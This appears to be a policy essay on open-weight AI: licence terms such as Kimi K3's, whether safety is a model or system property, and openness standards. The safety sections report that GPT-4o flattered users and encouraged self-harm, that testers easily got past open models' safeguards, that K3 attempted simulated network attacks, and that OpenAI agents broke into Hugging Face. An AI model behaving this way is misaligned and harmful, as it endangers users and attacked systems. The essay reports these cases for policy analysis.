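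Large developers often use several licences. Google, for example, had 638 models under Apache 2.0 and 329 under its own Gemma terms. None of the 70 models on Meta's Llama account had a standard open source licence. Toscano finds that companies generally reserve custom licences for their largest models and release smaller or older ones on permissive terms. A company can truthfully advertise hundreds of permissively licensed models while restricting the one that most customers want.

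Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on one another's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts 162 types of licence on Hugging Face and finds that modified models often have looser terms than the originals. In some cases a non-commercial licence was replaced with the MIT licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the transitions from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A developer can't normally give away rights that the original owner withheld, so a start-up that relies on the new licence may be infringing without knowing it.

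Some of this is probably carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues' audit found the full licence text missing from most permissively labelled models and from 96.5% of datasets, but from only 8.1% of applications. Programmers evidently know how to include a licence, but the habit hasn't carried over to models, even at large AI companies. Toscano suggests that Hugging Face require uploaders to choose a licence and then check it.

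### The terms of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July under a new licence. The licence begins much like the MIT licence. Anyone may use, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model without paying a fee, as long as they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. The licence does not list forbidden uses.

The main restriction applies to companies in the business of "Model as a Service", which means giving customers access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. All their revenue counts towards the threshold, whether or not it comes from K3.

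Another clause requires commercial products that use K3 to prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Both clauses exempt purely internal use and K3 obtained through Moonshot's official products or certified partners.

The insurance start-up could build on K3 for free. If its revenue reached $25 million a year, it still wouldn't need an agreement, because a model embedded in a claims product doesn't count as Model as a Service. If it then let insurers send K3 their own prompts through a programming interface, it would probably be in the hosting business and above the threshold, so it would need Moonshot's agreement even for its original product. The same could happen if a large cloud company bought the start-up, since the revenue and hosting business of affiliates count too.

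Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. According to the newsletter, Moonshot will probably get a share of the platforms' revenue, which would help pay for an expensive model that other companies could otherwise sell without paying anything. The article also describes a legal risk for Moonshot, since American officials might struggle to stop companies from downloading public files but have clearer powers to block a contract with a Chinese company.

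The restriction may also make it harder for customers to find a cheaper host for K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter on release day, most at Moonshot's own price. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page blamed the licence and predicted little price competition. That may be right, but first-day prices are weak evidence, and a 1.56-terabyte model is expensive for anyone to run.

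Other Chinese developers are also looking for ways to charge. In September, *免费的代价*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, said that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) were starting to use open source licences as a way to charge. According to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning, MiniMax called the licence for its M2.7 model "MIT-style" but banned commercial use without written permission.

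### Is Kimi K3 open source?

On 18 July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called K3 the world's largest open source model, although nobody outside Moonshot could download it yet.

Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, objected a week later. He reserves the term for models whose architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public, under licences that allow unrestricted use, modification and redistribution. OLMo and GPT-NeoX qualify, but he argued that K3 would be open-weight at best, even after Moonshot released the files. His main concern was education. When he asked the Kimi app to make an app about major protests in history, the result left out all of China's. He argued that a teacher would need the training data to check whether it had ever included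 those protests.

Jasser notes that he tested the app rather than the weights, so a filter in the product may have caused some of what he saw. He also expected the training pipeline to stay closed, but Moonshot later published three pieces of its training infrastructure and a technical report. K3 is therefore more open than he predicted, though it doesn't meet his standard.

Moonshot's supporters used the term more loosely. *Kimi K3全面开源*, from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, described K3 as "fully open source" and emphasised that anyone could download it and use it freely, both internally and in products. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) also reported that K3 had a modified MIT licence. Moonshot had used that name for its K2 licence, which required only credit from large businesses, but, as Willison notes, it dropped the name for K3.

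Willison also credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" in its own materials. The heading "Open Frontier Weights" in a copy of Moonshot AI's model card supports him. The head of the company's enterprise business was less careful, saying before the weights came out that Kimi used internationally accepted open source licences and would stay on the open source path, according to *月之暗面回應三大爭議*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

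The critics are right that K3 is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standards. Its hosting clause discriminates against a type of business, which would disqualify it even if Moonshot published all its data. K3 is still open-weight, because anyone can download the weights. Some Hugging Face users denied this because large hosts need permission, but they confused the right to use the weights with access to them. An entry in Mozilla's framework could record that the weights are public, the training code is partly public, the data is closed, and the licence is permissive except for large hosting businesses.

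### The dispute over use restrictions

K3's licence restricts businesses mainly by their size and type. RAIL licences and acceptable use policies restrict what people do with a model. The argument for them is that developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a licence is one of the few forms of control they have left. It gives them grounds to sue, and it may deter companies that have lawyers and care about their reputations. Basdevant and colleagues add that a detailed policy helps people who build on a model, because its developers can't foresee every application. The developers of BLOOM and StarCoder, two prominent language models, chose RAIL licences.

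Opponents of use restrictions object on principle, because the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. A programmer who releases open source software accepts that an arms manufacturer may use it, and in return nobody who builds on it has to ask whether their work is acceptable. Developers combine many components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, the insurance start-up would have to comply with all of them. The director of EleutherAI has argued that standard open source licences make code easier to combine and protect both owners and users from frivolous claims, whereas custom licences hurt the ecosystem.

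There is also the practical objection that many of the forbidden acts, such as fraud or exploiting children, are already crimes, and someone willing to commit them is unlikely to be put off by a licence. Restrictions make the most difference where the law permits something that the developer opposes, such as military use. The developer is then making rules for everyone who uses its model, and whether people welcome that depends largely on what they think of the rules.

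Enforcement is difficult because a developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* argues for better ways to find out. Restrictive terms were also lost in about a third of the transitions that Jewitt and colleagues studied, and a clause can't deter people who have never seen it. This doesn't show that any of them misused a model, and evidence that the clauses prevent misuse is also lacking.

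Commercial terms are easier to enforce because the conduct is public. A company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find it with a web search. Even a missing credit can be discovered. According to BestHub, the coding company Cursor admitted that it had used Kimi K2.5 and promised to be more open about the models behind its products, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had complied with the licence through a hosting partner. Moonshot would find it much harder to detect someone using the same weights on a private server to write fraudulent emails.

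## Safeguards and the claim that safety depends on the whole system

Safeguards are the third attribute in Mozilla's framework, and its claim about safety depends on them. In Mozilla's August post, Surman argues that a model's deployment, safeguards, moderation and governance matter "just as much" to its safety as the model itself. The Columbia Institute of Global Politics, summarising the same journal article, asks assessors to examine the surrounding system "alongside the underlying model itself".

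It is hard to dispute that a model's safety depends partly on where it is used. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites research on speech-to-text models that write up medical consultations. Some of the records contained racial commentary and invented treatments. The same mistakes in podcast subtitles would mostly be an annoyance, and nobody could tell from a model's weights which of these uses it would be put to.

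People disagree about a stronger version of the claim, that the rest of the system matters so much to safety that releasing a model's weights adds little danger. Surman and his co-authors don't quite assert this, but anyone who uses their claim to defend open weights has to assume something close to it.

### Why a model can't tell what its output is for

The argument comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in March 2024. Kapoor also co-wrote the preprint, which quotes the essay.

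The first example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click a link or open an attachment. The harmful part is whatever the link leads to, which the model writing the email has no access to. The model would have to refuse to write emails, even for honest marketers, to guarantee that it never helped a fraudster.

Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of misuse that relies on ordinary requests. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about laboratory work, so preventing a model from ever helping would mean making it refuse all questions about bioengineering. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They conclude that the main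 defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions to this conclusion, which the preprint only partly reports. Their sentence about safety at the model level begins "With a few exceptions", but Basdevant and colleagues quote it without those words. The exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A footnote in the preprint acknowledges that some content is inherently risky, but its example is sexual imagery made of people without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor had used that example too, and withdrew it after someone pointed out that consent can't be determined at the model level.

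A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a property of the model. Some measures work best in the model and others in the system or the place of deployment, and deciding where each belongs takes judgement.

This reply has become more persuasive as models have started to act on their own. A model that writes one email has no information about the fraud, but an agent that breaks into a network over several hours handles the target's files, so it has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model to lack. The argument from missing context is therefore weaker for agents than for chatbots, but it still partly applies. An agent may be unable to distinguish a criminal from a security tester hired by the network's owner, because both could give it the same instructions.

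### Which safeguards survive a download

Basdevant and colleagues divide safeguards into release type, user policy and guardrails. The table lists them and compares what happens when the provider runs the model and when somebody else does.

| Safeguard | When the provider runs the weights | When someone else runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The provider can pause or reverse it | It ends once the weights are public |
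| Gated access for registered or vetted people | The provider can close an account | It limits who gets the first copies, but people can pass them on |
| Hosted service alongside the download | Users get whatever moderation the provider applies | Users can ignore it |
| Acceptable use policy | The provider can cut off people who break it | It may bind them legally, but the developer rarely sees what they do |
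| Channels for reporting harm and seeking redress | The provider can investigate and change the service | Reports can improve the next version, but don't change existing copies |
| Safety training | It works imperfectly | It remains until someone removes it |
| System prompt with moderation rules | The provider writes it | The user writes it |
| Hand-written rules and filters | They apply to every customer | The user decides |
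| Separate moderation models that check requests and answers | They apply to every customer | The user decides |

Of these safeguards, only safety training is part of the weights. Because it is so easy to undo, the preprint's appendix calls current methods "worthless" as protection for released weights. It also reports the view that this training protects against accidental harm but not intentional harm. That seems right, since a charity that downloads a model, for example, has no reason to remove its refusals and will probably be glad to have them.

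The list omits monitoring how people use a model and withdrawing it, two controls that a provider loses by releasing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor called monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. A provider can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much more informative than judging each request as it arrives, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They added that there was little reliable evidence of how well this worked, because companies disclosed so little. The framework includes usage records as part of the product, so an assessor who filled in only the safeguards entry could miss them.

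### The same weights in two systems

Suppose the tenants' charity with the housing chatbot uses a hosting company that checks requests with a moderation model, looks for patterns of abuse and closes suspicious accounts. A fraudster who wants to send tenants fake demands for money could open an account with the same host. Each letter he asked for might look innocent, but the host would have reason to investigate a new customer who requested several thousand in one night.

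If a user runs a model's weights on his own machine instead of through a hosted service, no host can see what he is doing. He chooses the system prompt and the filters, and nobody can close his account. He may not need to remove the model's refusals himself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

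The example supports the modest claim, because identical weights carry quite different risks in the two systems. But it also undermines the bolder one, because whoever downloads a model chooses the system around it, and someone who wants to do harm will choose one without safeguards. The worst that people could do with released weights therefore depends largely on the model. To estimate it, an assessor should ignore the safeguards that the developer recommends and test what the model can do without them.

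But the fraudster doesn't control the tenants' email service, which may still catch his messages, or their bank, which may stop the payment. "The surrounding system" can mean the software that runs the model or the world in which people use its output. A developer who releases the weights gives up control of the software but leaves these outside defences in place. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over how good those defences are.

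### A release can't be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

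The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had made the same point in 2024, concluding that nobody could feasibly reverse a release of model weights. It noted that people also get around the safeguards on closed models, but that a company hosting a model can respond.

Because external filters are easy to switch off, researchers have tried to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems most durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and it has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology. It works less well on general tendencies such as toxicity,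 and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It may also suit cybersecurity poorly, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Even the best of these methods only delays attackers and makes their work harder. Casper and colleagues expect that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on any model, so the practical aim is to make this too much trouble for most people. Still, the research leads to an awkward conclusion for Surman and his co-authors. When the threat is deliberate misuse, the safety of an open-weight model depends more on its weights than the safety of a closed model does, because the weights are the only part the developer can still influence.

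Staged release gives a developer time to do this work before it loses control of the model. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The weights were public by late September, when Anthropic researchers published their tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The delay may have allowed Z.ai to fix other problems, but it didn't make the model's refusals robust.

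### What a release adds to existing risk

The main reply to these objections is that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Criminals, for example, wrote phishing emails before language models existed, and they can also misuse closed models.

In February 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others published a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which Basdevant and colleagues summarise. A recent experiment shows how the steps work. Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in Firefox before users receive the updates. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

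| Step | Applied to the Firefox experiment |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal wants to steal files and passwords from people who visit a web page |
| Analyse the existing risk without open models | The delay was already a known weakness, which skilled people could exploit; closed models might also help, but their providers can watch for it |
| Analyse the existing defences | Browser updates protect users once they arrive |
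| Present evidence of the added risk | GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each |
| Analyse how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Mozilla can shorten the delay, but other software may take much longer to reach its users |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | The experiment doesn't show how many criminals would try this, or what a skilled person would charge for the same work |

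The steps show where people disagree, though they don't produce a number. People who think skilled attackers are cheap and plentiful will conclude that GLM-5.3 adds little, while those who think skilled attackers are scarce will conclude that it adds a lot, because many more people can afford $1,000.

Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators applied the method in 2024 and found that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk of sexual images being made of people without their consent. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is consistent with the image finding, and evidence of actual harm is stronger than a test score. The cybersecurity finding is too old to rely on now because it was about much weaker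 models.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If assessors compare each new open model only with the one before it, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5%, it grows by 63% overall (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Closed models are also a difficult baseline because the public can use them only with their safeguards on. An equally capable open model could still help a criminal whom the closed model would refuse.

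### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This could cover a large share of use, because the biggest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are too large for most people to run themselves. A determined criminal could still avoid these standards by renting bare machines and running a model on them. Smaller models also catch up quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less.

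Other defences, such as email scanners, protect the target. They work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or none, so they appeal even to people who favour restricting weights. But they cost money, and the developers who release models don't pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think developers should bear some of the costs of misuse, but there is no legal tool to make them do so.

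Supporters of open weights also argue that outside scrutiny makes models safer. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a near-frontier model. François and colleagues add that developers who run their own copy can keep control of their safety tools. They also cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

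The comparison with security software is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. When researchers find a flaw in an open source web server, the people who run the server want the repaired version, but people who exploit a model's easily removed refusals want to keep the version they have. Scrutiny can therefore improve the next model and protect honest users of the current one, but it does much less to stop malicious users.

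### The second Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia took up these questions at a second workshop, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 people took part. During six weeks of preparation, a group of twelve wrote a 40-page background document. People from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, as well as researchers and campaigners, helped write the published proceedings.

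According to François and colleagues, nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe without knowing its intended use, because acceptable harms differ between a school and a hospital, for example. They compare AI to cars. A car safety standard may protect only the driver or also pedestrians, and a larger car may be safer for its occupants but more dangerous for everyone else. An assessor therefore has to decide whose safety counts, which can't be determined from the model's weights either.

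The participants drew up a research agenda with five parts, which informed the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025:

- how affected communities can help design safety systems
- better content filters, including for images and audio
- safety tools for people who build with open models
- the risks of AI agents
- harms that existing definitions of safety leave out

They also listed the available safety tools and looked for gaps. They found no open test of a model's safety for children. Most content filters were for English text in chatbots, and few tools monitored a model once people were using it. These gaps are serious if safety depends on the whole system. Paid closed models usually come with some filters, but a company that downloads an open model has to find its own and make them work together. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains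 open source safety tools.

The workshop concentrated on unintended harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and mostly left out skilled and determined attackers. François and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that debates about openness focus on malicious people and neglect careless deployment, which causes many of today's most pressing problems. That is a good reason to study carelessness. The claim that safety depends on the whole system is strongest for careless developers, who will often use a good filter if one is available. But the agenda does little to answer the objection about people who download a model to misuse it.

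### Dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

Most of the recent evidence is about cybersecurity. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release in June 2026, though still well behind the best closed American models. Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

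In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack. K3's result is such a warning, although the simulated network was an easy target. No staff or software defended it, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack. The result gives some support to both sides. A real company with good defences would be harder to break into, as the claim that safety depends on the whole system implies, but a small company with poor defences might resemble the simulation.

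The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have these safeguards on. An ordinary criminal can use K3 at full strength but gets only a restricted version of a closed model. K3 might therefore be more useful to him, despite its lower score.

Several groups have tested open-weight models' safeguards, with similar results. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack systems. AISI got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with little difficulty. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Anthropic's tests, the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.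 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous, but the government institutes and SaferAI don't sell models.

These results support the view that the surrounding system matters, since much of Claude's advantage on safety comes from controls that Anthropic can apply because it runs the model. But a company that controls a model may not use that control well. When the institutes published their K3 results on 23 July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights and could still have refused or monitored requests, yet K3 attempted the attacks. OpenAI also had full control of the closed models whose agents broke into Hugging Face that month.

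The evidence about biology is thinner. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 will answer, but not that its answers would help anyone make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen are harder than getting the information. Models have become far more capable since then and might now help with those practical steps too, but a refusal rate can't show whether they do.

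The time by which open models trail closed ones also matters. Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity. AISI treats such a lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers get similar ones without the safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use this time by giving only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and that GLM-5.3 now has strong abilities of the same kind. But if Barry's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from before Mythos Preview, so the two may not be equally capable.

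The months of restricted access are probably the best evidence that governance can reduce a model's risk. They also show the limits of the bolder claim, because restricting one company's model did not stop another company from releasing weights with similar abilities. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. Preparation is also part of the surrounding system, but a model's developer controls little of it. Preparation depends on how quickly software companies ship fixes and on whether hospitals, councils and small businesses install them.

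## How the framework compares with tests, grades and scores of openness

Mozilla's inventory describes a release but gives no verdict on it. Four other schemes start from similar lists and do reach a verdict. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a pass-or-fail definition, and the Linux Foundation sorts models into three classes. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands score models feature by feature. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance requires openness and adds conditions about harm and public benefit. These schemes can reach opposite conclusions about a model even when everyone agrees on what its developer released.

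### A test with no partial credit

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) rests on four freedoms that come from free software. People must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To exercise these freedoms, they need the system in the preferred form for modifying it. Version 1.0 requires this form to include the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data.

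The code needs an OSI-approved licence. The weights need only approved "terms", a word the OSI chose because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. A licence may require people to release modified versions on the same terms, but it may not restrict what they use the system for.

A release that lacks any one of these elements fails the test. A company that advertises only "open source weights" must still supply the training code and data information behind them.

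The Open Source Initiative (OSI) bases its data requirement on why a developer hasn't published its data. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share any data they can lawfully pass on. They must list data that is public or for sale and explain where to get it. A description is enough only for data that nobody may share, such as medical records. The definition itself is less strict. It requires a listing of public data but never plainly requires developers to hand any data over, so a developer that withholds data it could lawfully share and a critic who objects could both cite the OSI.

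Volunteers tested models against the definition while the OSI was drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible terms, or both.

The OSI says these results are not certifications and that it won't review individual AI systems, just as it doesn't review software projects. Software doesn't need such reviews because the OSI approves licences and anyone can see which licence a project uses. With AI, somebody also has to judge whether the code is complete and the data information is good enough, and nobody is responsible for doing that.

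### Classes that depend on licences

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF) distinguishes completeness from openness, two ideas that people often combine in the word "open". *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness as how many of the materials behind a model its developer has released, and openness as whether the licences let people use them freely. A model's class depends on its completeness, but with one exception, only openly licensed items count.

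| Class | Required items, in addition to those of the class above it in this table |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints |

A model gets the highest class for which it has every required item. If the weights or any other Class III item lacks an open licence, the model gets no class, even if the developer has published everything else. The exception is the training data in Class I, which can have any licence or none. White and colleagues accept that most pre-training text is under copyright and that developers have no right to license it.

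The MOF has three classes, but White and colleagues say it does not measure degrees of openness. In their view, each component is either open or not, and the classes show how much of the whole a developer has opened. The preprint of Mozilla's framework also lists the MOF among binary approaches.

Developers can work out their model's class with a website called the Model Openness Tool. They choose a licence from a menu for each component they have released and leave the other fields blank. The tool then calculates the class and produces a badge and a file listing the open components. The Linux Foundation doesn't check the answers, but anyone who thinks a developer has exaggerated can file a dispute. Otherwise, White and colleagues rely on developers' honesty and concern for their reputations.

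The MOF and the OSAID overlap, but neither is simply a stricter version of the other. A model could pass the OSAID and not qualify for any MOF class, because the OSAID doesn't require evaluation results or a model card. A Class II model could fail the OSAID, because the MOF requires the code that filtered the training data only for Class I.

### Scores for separate features

The Radboud researchers began their ranking in July 2023 under the name Opening Up ChatGPT. They rated each model as closed, partly open or fully open on thirteen criteria. In February 2025 they relaunched the ranking as the European Open Source AI Index. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe openness as a matter of degree and a composite, more like press freedom than temperature. A press freedom ranking combines separate judgements about law, politics and society, and readers can check each one to see why a country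 did badly.

The European Open Source AI Index groups its features under availability, documentation and access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld count fifteen features, but the index lists fourteen. Five cover the availability of data, weights and training code. Six cover documentation, including a peer-reviewed paper. The other three are an easy-to-install package, access through a programming interface, and the licence. Each entry has a short note and usually a link to the evidence, so readers can check the judgement.

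The European Open Source AI Index has no pass mark. On 27 August 2026 it listed 123 models, apparently from most to least open. The first was YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, and the last was Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton.

A model's result depends heavily on each scheme's rules. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, is third on this list. But White and colleagues call BLOOM only "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses, so it has no MOF class. The OSI's volunteers also found that the licence kept it from passing. The index's ranking will make sense to someone who wants to study BLOOM, but a company that wants to use it without conditions will agree with the Linux Foundation.

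By contrast, CrystalCoder passed the volunteers' test, but Crystal, apparently from the same family, ranks 111th in the index. Either the index entry is missing some evidence or the volunteers were less demanding about documentation.

### Openness with social conditions

The Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a registry of open software, data, content and AI systems that contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In 2023 it worked with UNICEF on a scheme that recognised different degrees of openness for data, models and code. It has since chosen a very high threshold for openness instead.

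*AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) explains the current rules, which require developers to publish, under an open licence, all the data they used to train, validate and test the system. Developers must also release the code and weights on open terms, and document the system well enough for a skilled outsider to use and adapt it. Finally, they must explain how they considered the effects on vulnerable groups, tested for bias and misuse, and reduced any harm they found. A developer can meet the OSAID without addressing bias, misuse or effects on vulnerable groups, because the OSI treats safety as a separate discussion.

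The Digital Public Goods Alliance reviews every application, and its approval lasts one year. Its *DPG Registry* lists 243 digital public goods, only three of which are AI systems. The foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) says there are none, though the summary says "very few". The foreword may have been out of date.

For a report commissioned by the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people, who consistently described openness as a spectrum. The report recommends that the alliance adopt the MOF as a common vocabulary for degrees of openness, "rather than as a definitive pass/fail measure", and allow controlled access to sensitive data.

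The alliance's staff disagreed in June 2026. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) say that a system either is a digital public good or isn't, and that to qualify it should meet the MOF's top class, which requires open training data. They fear that a looser rule would make the label mean less over time. They admit that their threshold excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, and the alliance is reviewing how its data rule applies to AI.

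The alliance's threshold is higher than Class I, which accepts training data under any licence. The disagreement shows that people can use the same list of components in different ways. The Linux Foundation uses the MOF to award classes, Stinckwich and colleagues would use it as a vocabulary, and the alliance bases a pass mark on it.

### Laying the standards over the framework

Basdevant and colleagues expected people to use their own list this way, applying the MOF or the OSI's definition to it as a standard. If they are right, an assessor should be able to fill in one inventory and then apply whichever standard she likes.

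Most of the MOF's items have a place in Mozilla's framework. Those for code, architecture and evaluation data have close equivalents. The MOF's single item for datasets covers several of Mozilla's, and its model card, data card and reports all belong under documentation. The main items without an equivalent are sample outputs, which are optional, and the configuration file, which only describes the release. An assessor who used Mozilla's framework and recorded the licence beside each component could therefore work out a model's MOF class.

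Working backwards from a MOF record is harder, because the configuration file leaves out any component without an open licence. If Moonshot prepared one for Kimi K3, the weights would not appear in it, although anyone can download them. The Model Openness Tool's web pages do distinguish components with unsuitable licences from those the developer hasn't released.

The OSAID is harder to match to Mozilla's framework, because version 1.0 replaced the draft's eleven MOF components with three broad requirements. The requirements for code and weights are still easy to find in Mozilla's inventory, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* credits the Linux Foundation and Mozilla with the component analysis behind the OSAID.

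The data requirement in the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is the hardest one to check with Mozilla's framework. Under the OSAID, a developer can sometimes provide a description of a dataset instead of the dataset itself, depending on whether they could lawfully share the data. An assessor therefore needs to know why the developer withheld it. Mozilla's framework lists the dataset as a component and its description as an attribute, but it has no entry for the developer's reasons, although Basdevant and colleagues encourage developers to give them.

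The OSI's definition and the MOF leave out much of the system stack. The OSI applies its definition to whole systems as well as models, but its detailed requirements are about training and running a model. The MOF accepts interface and deployment code as optional extras. Neither requires a developer to disclose its system prompt, usage records or moderation filters. A company could keep all of these secret for a chatbot built on a Class I model, and the model's badge would still be accurate. The alliance covers some of these omissions in its questions about harm, but it mostly asks for explanations.

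The preprint's claim holds for models if the assessor adds licences and reasons to the inventory. No standard exists for the rest of the system.

### Apertus and Kimi K3

People can download both Apertus and Kimi K3. The table below records the parts of each release that matter most to the four schemes. The Apertus column describes the 70-billion-parameter version from September 2025, not the newer Apertus 1.5.

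| Entry in Mozilla's framework | Apertus | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Public and documented | Closed |
| Fine-tuning data | Public | Closed |
| Training code | Public, in several repositories | Partly public: three pieces of training infrastructure |
| Weights | Base, fine-tuned and intermediate versions | Public |
| Documentation | Model card, data sheets, technical report | Model card, technical report |
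| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Moonshot's own, with restrictions on large hosting businesses |
| Type of release | Public download | Public download |
| Products | Services run by other organisations | Moonshot's own app and service, and other hosts |

Most of the Apertus entries come from the Radboud index, which links to the developers' files. *Apertus*, an announcement on the OSI's forum, also says that the developers released the training code, documentation of the datasets and intermediate checkpoints under a permissive licence. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, gave the developers' public summary of the training data an A and an A+.

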